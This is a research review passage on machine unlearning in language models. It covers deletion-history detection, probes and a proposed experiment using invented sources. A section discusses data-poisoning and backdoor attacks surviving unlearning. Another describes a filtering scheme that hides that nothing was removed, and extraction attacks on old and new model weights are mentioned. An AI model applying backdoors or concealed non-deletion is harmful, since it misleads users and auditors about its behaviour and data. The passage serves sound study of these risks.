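Three families of methods were tested on the abstracts with Llama, where the membership comparison was valid. One alternated gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Another combined negative preference optimisation with training on the retain set. The third, SCRUB, trained a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on retained texts and diverge from them on deleted ones. Exact retraining passed every requirement in all three runs, but no tested configuration of the three methods passed.

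For gradient ascent, the membership score alone would have been misleading. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths, and four gave average scores in the acceptable range around 0.5, but those four also raised perplexity on the retained texts by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. Averages over the runs could also mislead. At one gentler strength, the averages over three runs met the shift and utility requirements, but only one run met both, and none met the membership requirement.

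The shift also has to be compared with a baseline. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on 200 fresh texts without deleting anything, the error on the forget set rose by 13 per cent of the retraining effect for the abstracts and 6 per cent for the books. Repeating the original fine-tuning with different random choices produced almost no shift.

These results cover two small models, one lightweight form of fine-tuning and a limited range of settings, so they do not show that the three methods always fail. "Retrained" also has a narrow meaning here, because the base models' original training data may have included the same texts. Gulati and Wunder did not ask the models about the facts in the texts. Gentle unlearning may well have left those facts in place where it left the deleted abstracts too familiar.

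### Evidence that a deletion took place

A membership test checks whether a model still responds to a text as though it had been in the training data. An investigator may instead want to know whether someone altered the model to unlearn that text. Evidence of such a change, called the model's deletion history, can exist even if nothing of the text remains.

Gulati and Wunder show that an investigator who still has the original model can identify deleted texts even after exact retraining. They ranked deleted texts against retained ones by how much the error on each text changed between the original model and the retrained one. Both this method and a similar one that also used the model's gradients had a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The deleted texts were identifiable because the original model predicted them better than the retrained model did, not because the retrained model had kept them.

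A detector that ranks texts this well can still be wrong about many of the texts it flags if few texts were deleted. Suppose a developer has deleted one text for every 100 retained, and a detector flags 99 per cent of the deleted texts and 1 per cent of the retained ones. About half of the flagged texts will be false alarms. At that ratio, Gulati and Wunder estimate that between 37 and 79 per cent of the texts flagged by their two best detectors would be deleted ones.

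An old copy of a model can help reveal what was deleted, as well as the fact that something was. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes a way to extract deleted data even after exact retraining, using token scores from both the old and new models. Those scores are available when a developer publishes the weights. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several other attacks that exploit the difference between the two models. If someone had saved the old model, comparing it with the retrained one could still point to the Ruiz article.

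Approximate unlearning can give the deletion away without an old copy. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, made Llama-2 models forget a single question and answer each, until they no longer gave the original answer. They then tried to pick out the forgotten question from a list of five, where guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Their test is called FUMA, and an earlier version of the paper, *FUMA*, reports these results:

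| What the investigator examined | Forgotten question identified |
|---|---|
| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| Prediction error on the question | 19.8% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the added weights relative to the original weights | 99.0% |

The gradient is the change that training on the question would make to the weights. The researchers had unlearned each fact with low-rank adaptation, which changes only a small set of added weights. The gradient in these weights was unusually large for the forgotten question. Comparing gradients still identified that question 98 per cent of the time among 1,000 candidates. When the researchers searched 2,878 questions by topic, without a short list, they found the right one for 27 of 30 models.

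So a model can fail a question about a fact and still contain evidence that someone made it forget that fact. But the signal probably comes from the unlearning itself. Each model went through 600 passes over one question and answer, which is likely to produce a signal whatever the model had learned before. Deepak and colleagues do not report applying the same procedure to a model that had never learned the fact, a comparison that would show how much of the signal depends on having learned it. In the original weights alone, the gradient identified the question only 33 per cent of the time. A developer who merged the added weights into the original ones before releasing the model would also prevent an investigator from comparing the two.

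Unlearning can leave traces in a model's answers to unrelated prompts. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell from a model's outputs whether it had undergone unlearning. The classifiers were right more than 90 per cent of the time even when the prompts had nothing to do with the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. Such a detection shows that someone used an unlearning method on the model, but not that the model retains anything from a particular newspaper.

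### Predictions around a forgotten text

A model might predict a deleted passage about as well as a new one but still react differently to small changes in its wording. In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson (2025) looked for such differences by replacing some words in each text with words of similar meaning and measuring the model's prediction error on every version. They then trained a classifier on the error patterns to distinguish forgotten, retained and held-out texts.

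The error varied less from version to version around forgotten texts than around other texts. Averaged over the models and benchmarks, the classifier identified forgotten texts with a ROC-AUC of about 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the best of the simpler methods. On paraphrased texts, the figures were 0.72 and 0.62.

The averages combine very different results from different benchmarks. For MUSE's books, and for TOFU with ten forgotten authors, the score was between 0.54 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. It was much higher on WMDP, which accounted for six of the ten combinations of model, data and unlearning method in the detailed results. WMDP has no held-out texts, so the researchers used its test set. For four of the six methods, the classifier identified those texts almost perfectly. That may reflect differences between two kinds of text rather than the model's training, much as BookMIA's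 comparison group made the membership test's results misleading.

Cohen and colleagues call the flat pattern a sign of residual memory, but also say it shows that the model has lost its sensitivity to the forgotten text. They give no results for a retrained model, so the pattern could be a trace of the source or a side effect of unlearning. The flat pattern doesn't contradict the large gradients in FUMA, because those gradients measure the effect of changing the model's weights, whereas REMIND changes the words of the text.

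### Proof of deletion without removal

Someone who asks a developer to delete their data may want evidence that the developer has done so. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, call this auditability. Their measure starts from the average gap between the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to the words of an answer:

gap = average of [log(original model's probability) − log(unlearned model's probability)]

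If the gap is large for deleted data and close to zero for retained data, the developer can show that the deleted data received special treatment. Auditability is how well the gap separates deleted from retained data, measured by ROC-AUC.

Tiwary and colleagues scored eleven unlearning methods on four measures: how well the models forgot facts, how well they retained facts, auditability, and leakage, meaning how easily an outsider could recognise the deleted data from the model's answers. A score of 1 was best on each measure. No method did well on all four.

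These results come fairly close to the experiment needed here, because the researchers measured both facts and something besides facts in the same models. When representation misdirection (RMU) removed ten of TOFU's authors from an 8-billion-parameter model, the model scored 0.99 for forgetting and 0.99 for retaining the other authors, but only 0.45 for leakage. The facts had almost disappeared from its answers, but an outsider could still identify the deleted authors because the answers about them looked abnormal. A retrained model would have made up normal-looking answers, so the abnormal ones are again evidence of the deletion rather than of the source.

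The proposed remedy has two stages. One trains the unlearned model to widen the gap for deleted data, which makes the deletion easier to prove but also easier for outsiders to detect. To hide the deletion again, the other stage takes draft answers from the original model, rejects any for which the gap is too large, and draws a new draft without the rejected words. With ten authors removed, the average scores rose to 0.93 for forgetting, 0.97 for retention, and nearly 1 for leakage and auditability.

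But the original model, which was trained on the deleted data, still writes the answers, and the unlearned model only helps to filter them. This system has removed nothing by the standard of exact retraining, yet it does better on average than the eleven methods that change the model. Someone who saw only its answers would have little chance of discovering that nothing had been removed.

### Poisoned training data

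Researchers have also tested whether unlearning can remove a behaviour the model learned from a source. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to make the model behave badly. In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, for instance, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained model then gives that label to any image with the patch. Retraining without any of the poisoned examples should remove this behaviour, so checking whether it remains is a good test of approximate unlearning.

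Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that existing unlearning methods did not remove the effects of several types of poisoning from image classifiers or language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. Some of these methods had seemed to work in other evaluations. The researchers concluded that the methods offered little advantage over retraining.

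Later results are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested image classifiers on poisoned examples that the developer had already identified, and the success of unlearning varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. One method could no longer preserve the model's general accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. In Rezaei and colleagues' results for language models, unlearning could undo the damage from false statements but not from swapped names.

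This is the best evidence that effects other than stored facts can survive unlearning. The model learned to give a certain label whenever a patch appears, which is not a fact stated in the training images. This behaviour is also hard to explain as a side effect of unlearning, since the attacker chose it beforehand. But an unlearning method that leaves a planted behaviour intact may also have left intact everything else the model learned from the poisoned examples. To show that the behaviour outlasts the facts, researchers would need poisoned documents that also state facts, and a model that has lost those facts.

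### Whether the trace is only a surviving fact

A sceptic could reply that any apparent trace of the Ruiz article is just Ruiz's job title, stored in a form the questions failed to detect. Decoders and reverse questions have recovered many answers that unlearned models no longer gave. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) also found that a little fine-tuning can quickly restore a model's original behaviour.

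Facts can be hard to detect in a model even when nobody has tried to hide them. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text containing email addresses, each of which appeared only once. At regular intervals they gave the model 25,000 prompts and checked which addresses it produced. Some addresses did not appear right after the model trained on them but appeared later, after it trained on other text that usually shared words with the address, such as the person's name. When the researchers removed such text and repeated that stage of training, only 10 of 177 addresses appeared. The later text may have supplied part of the address, because many addresses are made from a name. Even so, the model could fail to produce an address in 25,000 attempts and still have kept some trace of it.

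The objection is especially strong against membership scores, which usually cover a whole text, including the words that state its facts. For example, if a model raised the probability of the correct word "master" after "harbour" from 10 to 28 per cent, its total error on the Ruiz article would fall by one and a half bits, about the article's equal share of a large model's capacity. The entire membership signal could therefore come from one partly erased fact.

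Leaving the words "harbour master" out of the score would only partly help, because a model that still connects Ruiz with the harbour will also assign higher probabilities to "moorings" and "tides" in an article about her. A developer would have to show that the familiarity remained in passages that her job did not help to predict.

The objection is weaker against traces that never depended on a fact in the source. For example, the training-order signal differed between models that had learned the same facts, and a backdoor is a learned behaviour rather than a fact. If a sceptic also counted "the model learned about this person late" as a surviving fact, no result could be evidence of source traces, and the dispute would only be about what "fact" means.

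### No direct test so far

An experiment to test the central claim would need a language model that has lost a source's facts, a measurement of some effect that does not depend on those facts, and a retrained model for comparison. None of the experiments described so far has all three.

| Study | Whether the models lost the facts | What else the researchers measured | Comparison with a retrained model |
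|---|---|---|---|
| Jeung and colleagues | Partly | Familiarity of the whole document | Yes |
| Gulati and Wunder | Not reported | Familiarity of whole texts | Yes |
| Deepak and colleagues | Yes, when asked directly | Gradients on the forgotten question | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | Not reported | Error on altered versions of a text | No |
| Tiwary and colleagues | Largely, with some methods | Abnormal answers and changes from the original model | Yes |

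Jeung and colleagues' results are weak evidence that a model can lose facts from a document while the document stays familiar. RMU removed about a third of the facts found only in the deleted document, but the familiarity score stayed close to −100, the lowest possible score. But the document was so familiar at the start that the model could have lost much of that familiarity with little change in the score. The score also covered the words that stated the facts.

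The studies reviewed here give no direct evidence that a language model can lose a source's facts and keep other traces of the source. They do make this plausible, since unlearning often fails to remove planted behaviours and seldom matches retraining. But the remaining signals are most likely to have come from the unlearning, rather than from the source, in the models that most clearly stopped giving the facts. A wider search of the literature might find a study that tests both fact recall and a trace such as training order in the same unlearned models.

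## How to test facts and sources separately

A developer could run the missing experiment with invented sources, for the same reason that TOFU uses invented authors. The developer would train a model on two invented sources, A and B, make it forget A, and compare it with models that never trained on A.

### Two invented sources

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a suitable collection called FAKEWIKI. It contains 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places, events and other entities that do not exist. Each article has five short-answer questions. The collection also includes paraphrases, which reword an article's facts, and "anti-documents", which keep its name, topic and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts needed to answer the questions.

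Li and colleagues made FAKEWIKI to test methods of finding the training document behind a model's answer. Their best method placed a correct document in its top ten for 77 per cent of plain questions but only 18 per cent of indirect ones. All nine of their models trained on the whole collection, so a test of facts and source traces would have to leave some articles out of training.

A developer could divide 3,500 of the articles at random into six groups:

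| Group | Articles | Text in source A | Text in source B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1,000 | Article | None |
| B only | 500 | None | Article |
| Shared | 500 | Article | Paraphrase |
| Named only | 250 | Anti-document | None |
| Lures | 250 | Article | Anti-document |
| Unseen | 1,000 | None | None |

The model should forget the facts in the A-only group. As in DUSK, it should keep the facts in the shared group because B also states them. For the named-only group, A mentions the entities but answers none of the questions about them, so the model never learns those answers. The developer would have to use anti-documents that delete the facts rather than alter them, because the model would learn an altered fact as a new one.

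The idea for the lures comes from the 1984 experiment with patients, in which familiar questions made school or television a plausible source for an invented fact. Here A and B both discuss an entity, but only A gives the answer, so B is a plausible mistake when the developer asks the model where it learned the answer. Random assignment also gives A and B the same mix of subjects, so the model cannot identify the source from the subject alone.

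*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) is an alternative to FAKEWIKI. A language model generated fictional events and described each one in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. The researchers also tested the model on the questions without the documents, and marked those it could answer by guessing. A developer could put the news articles in A and the blog posts in B, and hold back some events entirely. A would then have its own style, so the developer could test whether that style survives unlearning.

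### Training the models

The developer trains the original model on A and B, mixed with ordinary text, then applies an unlearning method with A as the forget set. For the reference, the developer trains several new models from the same starting point, replacing A with the same amount of ordinary text. Without the replacement, the new models would also get less training than the original. Gulati and Wunder list this difference in training as a limitation of their comparison, in which the original models trained for 186 steps and the retrained ones for 150.

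Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, come closest to this design. They taught small language models two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, and trained reference models on the same text without the facts to be forgotten. They also retrained some of the reference models to see how much the results varied by chance. In the median model family, the prediction error on most facts varied by up to 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the most variable family, the figure was 2.92 nats, or a factor of about 19, so a single retrained model is a poor standard. Yang and Yeung measured the models' knowledge of the facts and any damage to their other abilities, but did not test for any trace of a source.

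To distinguish a source trace from deletion history, the developer needs one more model. The developer applies the same unlearning method to a model retrained without A. Any sign of A's entities in this model must come from the unlearning, because the model had nothing from A to retain.

### Scoring the facts

The developer should ask about each fact in several wordings that the unlearning method did not use. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, some unlearned models closely matched the reference on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, however, their prediction error averaged 2.82 nats lower than it would have been for facts they had never learned, so their probabilities for the right answers were about 17 times too high.

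Stronger cues help show whether a fact is gone or only hard to reach. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted invented biographies into models' training text and later asked the models for missing details. The weakest prompt gave only the person's name, while the strongest also gave the surrounding text. With the strongest prompts, a model with 8 billion weights was almost perfect on biographies that had appeared 16 times in training, but it did much worse with the name alone.

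The retrained models need to be tested with the same cues, because a cue can make an answer easier to guess. For the stroke patients who remembered which shop an item went into, the shop was easier to guess when the pairing made sense. If a stronger cue raises recall from 6 to 30 per cent in the unlearned model but only from 5 to 7 per cent in the retrained models, the unlearned model has kept some of the facts. If recall rises equally in both, the cue has only improved the guesses.

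Questions can still fail to detect suppressed facts. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and lowered the output scores of the words in the answers. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every check that relied on its outputs. The developer should therefore also train decoders to read answers from the hidden layers of both the unlearned and the retrained models.

### Scoring the traces

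The developer can test for A's wording with MUSE's continuation test, leaving out words that state facts. If A has its own stock phrases, the developer can also ask the model for a short article about an unseen entity and count how often those phrases appear. Facts from A would not help the model write that article, so if it used the phrases more often than the retrained models do, that would be evidence of a source trace.

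The probe tests whether a model's activations differ for names that appeared in A. The developer gives the model a neutral sentence containing each name and records the activations. The developer then trains the probe to distinguish 800 A-only entities from 800 unseen ones and tests it on the remaining 200 from each group. The probe separation is the share of these 400 entities that the probe classifies correctly, and guessing would be expected to give 0.50. Each model needs a new probe because unlearning may change how a model represents the entities.

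When Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a model from before fine-tuning, or shuffled the labels, their probes' accuracy fell to 50 per cent. Both checks would help here, because a higher score in either would suggest that something other than training on A distinguishes the groups.

Small samples make the shuffled-label check especially important. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish texts that a model had memorised from similar texts that it had not. They counted a probe that got nearly every answer backwards as successful, because its answers could simply be reversed. This is reasonable, but it raises the score expected by chance. In one test, they reported the best result from several layers, and about one in twenty runs with shuffled labels reached 0.93, so a score of 0.93 with the real labels would mean little.

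### Why the comparison needs unseen entities

Checking whether a probe can distinguish A's entities from B's is a poor test of whether A was removed. A model retrained without A has still seen B's entities, so a probe should separate the two groups easily. Perfect removal of A could even raise the probe's score, because the original model had seen both groups. A developer who expected successful unlearning to lower the score to 0.50 would reject exact retraining.

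Neither the A-only entities nor the unseen ones appear in the retrained models' training data. Because entities were assigned to A at random, these models have no systematic basis for distinguishing the two groups, and the probe should score about 0.50. This comparison must exclude the shared entities and the lures, since they also appear in B.

Groups that differ in other ways would not give this baseline, as Yong and colleagues found with aeroplanes. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in a dataset of 100 image classes. A probe recognised 85 per cent of the images in the missing class from a retrained model's internal states, but only 75 per cent from the original's. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) also scores a probe relative to the retrained model. Randomly assigning names should avoid most of this problem, but checking that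 requires running the probe on retrained models.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

A fixed pass mark can fail a good model. Yang and Yeung tried fixed limits on damage to the retained facts and on how closely a model returned to its earlier state after relearning the forgotten facts. Exact retraining met all their requirements in only 1 of 45 cases. The limit for the retained facts was so strict that even the original model, which had trained on them, failed it in 41 cases. It is better to require each score to fall within the range of the retrained models' scores, after allowing for the number of questions or entities.

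The number of comparison items also limits what a test can detect. Suppose a developer ranks *m* forgotten facts and *n* unseen facts by how well a model predicts them. If the model has no knowledge of either group, the chance that all the forgotten facts come out on top is

*p* = *m*! *n*! / (*m* + *n*)!

With four facts in each group, the smallest possible *p* is 1 in 70, or about 0.014. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 unlearned models at a time, so after correcting for multiple comparisons they needed a *p* below 0.0025 to reject a model. With four unseen facts, their test could not have rejected any model, however much it remembered. With 16, the smallest possible *p* was 1 in 4,845, and the test rejected 498 of 820 models. Adding unseen facts takes little compute because no model has to train on them, and it helps with a request like the one about the Ruiz article, which may contain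 only a few facts.

The scoring has to allow for a trace of the source to remain without the fact, which the models of human memory that Cooper and colleagues compared do not. The developer should therefore score every A-only entity for a trace, whether or not the model can still answer questions about it. The developer should also publish the separate scores and say what kind of probe produced them, because good recall results could mask a trace in a combined score.

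### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The last column is the average of five retrained models, whose individual probe scores range from 0.46 to 0.54.

| | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only in A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Shared facts | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Probe separation | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The unlearned model passes a recall test because it answers almost no questions about A's own facts and still recalls the facts that B also states. It fails the joint test because the probe separates A's entities from unseen ones far better than it does in any of the retrained models. Unlearning has closed 99 per cent of the gap between the original and retrained models in recall of A's facts, but only 47 per cent of the gap in probe separation.

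The few answers the unlearned model still gives cannot explain the probe's score. Of the 5,000 questions about A-only entities, the unlearned model answers one percentage point more than the retrained models do, or about 50 questions. Even if each of those questions concerned a different entity, and the probe identified all 50 entities and performed at chance on the rest, it would score only about 0.51.

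Facts that the questions missed could still explain the probe's success, so the developer also tests it on the named-only group. If the probe separates those entities from unseen ones too, it cannot be relying on hidden answers to the questions, because A contained no such answers about them. It might still detect the topic of A's text about them, so this check does not rule out every kind of surviving knowledge.

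The remaining possibility is that the probe has detected the unlearning. If the retrained model that went through the same unlearning scores 0.73, nearly all of the apparent trace comes from the unlearning. If it scores 0.51, the trace probably comes from A.

### A similar result in a small model

Rupa and Andy report a result similar to this example. They took a small model that had memorised nine planted secrets and trained it to imitate a model that had never seen them. Its probability of reproducing the secrets fell to about 0.00003, and it predicted other text about as well as the model it imitated. A probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the model that had never seen the secrets.

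This is stronger evidence than a high probe score alone because the comparison includes a model that never learned the secrets. But the probe may have detected the secrets themselves in suppressed form. Rupa and Andy did not separate the effects of a text's facts from the text's other effects, so the experiment does not show that a source trace can outlast the facts.

Their probes for natural text also pick up more than memorisation. To allow for ordinary differences between texts, they subtracted a probe's accuracy at distinguishing two sets of texts that the model had not memorised. This left an average advantage for memorised texts of 0.323 in one trained model and 0.188 in the same network untrained, with random weights. More than half of the apparent signal could therefore have come from the texts or the network's design.

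### Practical objections

Retraining a large model several times to check one deletion would cost far too much. Gulati and Wunder answer that developers need retrained models to check the test, not to process every deletion request. Developers could validate an unlearning method on a smaller model and then use it on other models, but it may not work as well there.

A developer about to train a large model can get much of the comparison without retraining, by randomly choosing which invented articles to add to the training data and which to hold back. After unlearning the added articles, the developer compares their entities with those in the held-back articles. Random assignment sets the expected probe score at 0.50, and questions about the unseen entities show how often the model guesses correctly. This would not help with the Ruiz article, since nobody chose at random whether to include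 it.

Wei and colleagues have already trained models in this way from scratch. They inserted each text between 0 and 256 times, and together the copies made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller training collection. They trained versions with and without the inserted texts, and the texts assigned zero copies can serve as unseen controls. They also trained three models with 1 billion weights that each received only one category of inserted text. A developer could unlearn the biographies, chats and test questions from the model of the same size that received all the categories, then compare it with the model that received only the copyright texts. However, this test would have only one reference model and no deliberately shared facts.

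Small fine-tuned models may also give a misleading picture of large ones. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorised more from the same number of copies, but models memorised less when the rest of the training collection was larger. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no detectable memorisation at the end. Fine-tuning experiments put the source last and often repeat it, so they may greatly exaggerate the trace that one article leaves in a commercial model. But the commercial model's larger size increases memorisation, so a small experiment cannot give even a reliable upper limit on that trace.

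A probe can also fail when a trace remains. Rupa and Andy trained a model to defeat their probes. In one middle layer, a new probe of the kind they had targeted scored 0.548, but the best of several other classifiers scored 0.789, and scores were higher still in the deepest layer. Some of these scores may reflect chance because they used so few texts, but there is still good reason to try several layers and kinds of classifier.

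The developer can also measure how faint a trace the probe can detect. Yang and Yeung made models with partial knowledge by averaging the weights of the original and retrained models in different proportions. If a probe detects a blend that is 20 per cent original model but misses one that is 10 per cent, a score near 0.50 rules out only traces stronger than the one in the 10 per cent blend. The blends are artificial, so this gives only a rough estimate of the probe's sensitivity.

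### Which scores each purpose requires

When the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, a slight trace of the source does little harm, so a model can pass with a high probe score. The developer should put more effort into trying to recover the dangerous facts with strong cues, decoders and further fine-tuning, especially if the probe score is high.

| Purpose | Facts only in A | Shared facts | A's wording | Probe separation |
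|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Match retraining, even with strong cues | Remove those covered by the request | Match retraining | Match retraining if appearing in A is itself sensitive |
| Copyright | No need to remove | Keep | Match retraining | Required only if the publisher objects to any use |
| Hazardous knowledge | No better than guessing, even with strong cues | Remove if hazardous | Remove if it reveals the method | Not required |
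| Corrupted data | Match retraining, with earlier correct answers restored | Keep if true | Match retraining | Match retraining |

Where the developer has to remove a shared fact, the reference models have to train without B's version as well as A's.
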